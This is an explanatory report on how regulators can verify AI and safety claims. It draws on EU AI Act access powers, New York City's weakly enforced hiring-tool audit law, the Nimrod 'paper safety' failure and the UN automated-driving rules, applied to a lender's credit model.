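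Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, full access to the provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data where their work requires it. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to assess conformity and have exhausted checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. For a regulated financial institution, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor, which would already be familiar with the lender's business.

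These powers can greatly strengthen the evidence for the second claim. The regulator could choose the files itself by drawing 60 application numbers at random from the mailing firm's list, rather than accepting the lender's selection. If it asked for the files by the next day, the lender would have little time to improve them.

Article 21 does not give the regulator access to logs that only the lender's vendor controls. If the lender only deploys the vendor's system, the regulator can request documents from the vendor as the provider, and can use the lender's duty to cooperate and financial services law to seek the rest. If neither company recorded the officer's estimate, the regulator can establish at most that the record is missing.

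The powers are also useful only if the supervisor exercises them. A supervisor with three specialists for 200 lenders will probably accept declarations most of the time. A lender that must produce randomly selected files once in ten years has much less incentive to keep its files in order than one that expects a request every quarter.

### Outside auditors, by law and by pledge

In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for outside audits. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and allow people to report auditors' misconduct. California's SB 813, introduced the same year, originally provided for private bodies to certify AI developers under the supervision of the state's attorney general. A certified developer would gain a defence against some injury claims. This defence resembles the European presumption of conformity, although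 a court would apply it rather than a market regulator. The greater the legal benefit of a certificate, the more it matters whether the certifier examined the system's behaviour or only the developer's procedures.

According to the Associated Press, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a regulator cannot treat a company's signature as creating an enforceable duty. The signature is, at most, evidence that the company intends to have a procedure.

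The terms of an outside audit also matter, as the Gujarat experiment and the investigation at OpenAI illustrate. A regulator should find out who chose and paid the auditor, which questions and records were excluded, and whether the auditor could publish an unfavourable conclusion.

### What New York's auditors found

New York City has already tried to regulate AI through mandatory outside audits. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares the tool's selection rates or scores across sexes, races and ethnicities. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

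The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published report 2024-N-6 in December 2025. *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (National Law Review, 2026) says the report concluded that the department had not designed or implemented an effective enforcement system. In terms of the four claims, the city had a law, but its enforcement failed in both design and operation.

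The clearest evidence came from a second check of the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had published and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and identified at least 17 potential problems. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned matters such as the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results.

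All 32 companies had published an audit, so a regulator who only checked whether the document existed would have passed them all. The department had a formal workbook for this kind of review and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither when deciding about potential violations.

A regulator cannot calculate a violation rate for New York employers from the 17 problems, which the Comptroller called potential and nobody has fully investigated. The 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits, so the sample excluded companies that used a tool but published no audit, and those may be the more serious offenders.

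The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Candidates may also find it hard to recognise a violation, since an employer that breaks the law may not tell them it uses a hiring tool. The small number of complaints was therefore almost no evidence that employers were complying.

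The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because the department's methods for finding such evidence had missed most of what the Comptroller found. The second deserves more sympathy, since thorough reviews cost money and an agency with a small budget has to choose its cases. Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

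The department would also have difficulty checking whether the law covers a particular employer. Under the department's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached by other means. An employer that says its managers treat the score as one factor among several may therefore be exempt. To check this, the department would need records of how managers used the scores. Yet the law's main public record is the bias audit, and an employer that considers itself exempt does not have to publish one.

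The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, and a follow-up by the Comptroller criticised it for this, according to City & State (2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The increase may well reflect better reporting, but agencies could also have bought more tools, and either way the total does not show how many tools went unreported.

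### The Nimrod aircraft and "paper safety"

A much older criticism of safety documents comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system. Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case, which declared the aircraft safe.

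Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review, argued that military safety cases had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts that the Ministry of Defence left the Nimrod safety case entirely to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their home base took part, and very few people there knew that the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, with about 40% of the risks still open or inadequately controlled, including the one that later destroyed a Nimrod.

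Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general, and several apply directly to AI audits:

- Authors set out to argue that a system was safe and did not look for ways in which it might be dangerous.
- They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.
- Outside consultants with little practical knowledge wrote the documents, often without having examined the aircraft.
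- Auditors checked the process by which someone had produced the safety case and neglected its substance.

The last criticism had also been made some years earlier, at a British inquiry into a fatal rail crash. The inquiry heard evidence that auditors followed paper trails when they should have checked what was actually happening, and that they rarely asked whether the safety case was adequate.

The lender could easily make the same mistake. Its risk register might list "misread payslip" with the entry "controlled: software alerts the officer". An auditor who confirmed that the risk had an owner, a control and an annual review would find nothing wrong. But R-2 let officers ignore the alert, so the control did not prevent the refusal of 14 March. Haddon-Cave cites a warning by the safety researcher Tim Kelly about a similar problem in safety cases that describe every hazard as acceptably controlled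 but refer the reader to a log with less reassuring details.

### Why documents are still worth having

Regulators still have reason to ask for documents after the Nimrod case. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and he recommended keeping them. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written with the people who operate the equipment. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", to discourage writers from assuming that the equipment is safe. The British government accepted 80 of the Nimrod Review's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK MAA, the regulator created after the review.

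The Nimrod Review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. This implies the method could have worked, but it is a judgement about events that never happened. In the same passage, the Review blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A better template might not have overcome that assumption.

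Documents have three uses that survive the criticism. First, they assign duties, so that a particular person has to answer for a missed check. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply to the engineer Nancy Leveson, makes a related point: having to produce a safety case is not an easy option for companies, because it makes them take much more responsibility for managing their risks. Second, documents expose omissions. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* lists "making the implicit explicit" as a benefit, although it warns that safety cases can become a paper exercise or be written by the wrong people. Third, documents set rules that auditors can check actions against. At the lender, the auditors could identify the lowered threshold as a failure of control because a written rule required someone to approve it.

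Finally, documents let investigators prove later what went wrong. Haddon-Cave could say how many of the Nimrod's risks were still open because somebody had listed them. Without the list, the inquiry would have found it harder to show what the ministry and its contractors had overlooked.

How much these benefits reduce accidents is uncertain. According to *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, almost no research has tested the claims that people make for safety cases. A regulator has decent reasons to require safety cases, but little measured evidence of how much safety they add. This favours spending at least part of a limited budget on tests and inspections.

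### Rules that ask for more than documents

The United Nations rules on automated driving combine documents with tests and evidence from use. They cover systems that perform the whole driving task while switched on. These systems must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

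The rules had not taken effect by early October 2026. National representatives approved them in June under two international agreements, which have different members:

| | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
| Vote in June 2026 | Unanimous among the parties present, more than half of the 62 members | 13 countries in favour, including the United States, China and Canada |
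| Recognition | Members accept one another's approvals | No mutual recognition |
| Next step | Automatic adoption unless enough members object | Countries put the rules into their own law |

The vote figures come from CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation to members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and enter into force the same day. The earliest likely date is the end of January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, the process depends on each country. Canada, for example, must pass its own regulation (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*).

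A manufacturer has to supply four kinds of evidence. The first is a safety management system for the whole life of the vehicle, which must be audited, according to UN News (2026). This evidence supports the claims that procedures exist and that staff follow them. The second is testing in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Tests can show whether the system handles particular dangers, but the manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible, since a car that brakes well in an unrealistic simulation may not do so on a wet road. The third is a safety case, in which the manufacturer uses this evidence to argue that the vehicle can safely perform the whole driving task. The fourth comes after the launch, when the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report on their performance.

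In-service reporting is the most important difference from the Nimrod's safety case, because it can show where the manufacturer's argument is wrong. If the safety case predicts that cars will stop for pedestrians at night and reports from the road show that some don't, the authority can act on the discrepancy. The vehicles must also record safety-relevant data, so if a manufacturer omits something from its report, as Cruise did, an investigator can compare the report with the recording.

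The rules also prohibit systems that keep learning on the road. This makes the evidence easier to interpret, because a system does not gradually change after it passes the tests. The lender's model changes only when someone retrains it, but that happens often enough to cause a similar problem. A regulator could reasonably require the lender to repeat its tests after each major update.

The driving rules may be weaker than they look. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that they depend more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods with a pass mark. This makes sense because driving involves countless different situations, and a manufacturer could tune its car to pass any fixed test. But it also means the authority must judge a long argument written by the company that wants approval, and the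 Nimrod's reviewers failed at this kind of judgment. Nobody yet knows how well authorities will do it, because the rules have no record of use.

The AI Act requires some of the same things of a lender, including a quality management system, technical documentation and monitoring after release. The main differences are that the lender assesses its own credit system and that the Act sets no benchmark like the competent and careful driver. A financial supervisor could propose one, for instance that loan officers using the AI system should make no more wrongful refusals than experienced officers working without it.

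To apply such a benchmark, the supervisor would need evidence of the errors. Ordinary reporting will capture many of the failures that matter on the road, because a collision leaves a damaged car and usually a witness or an insurance claim. When a lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid, no similar evidence reveals the mistake. The supervisor would have to require the lender to produce that evidence, for example by assigning applications to officers at random and comparing the officers' results every year.
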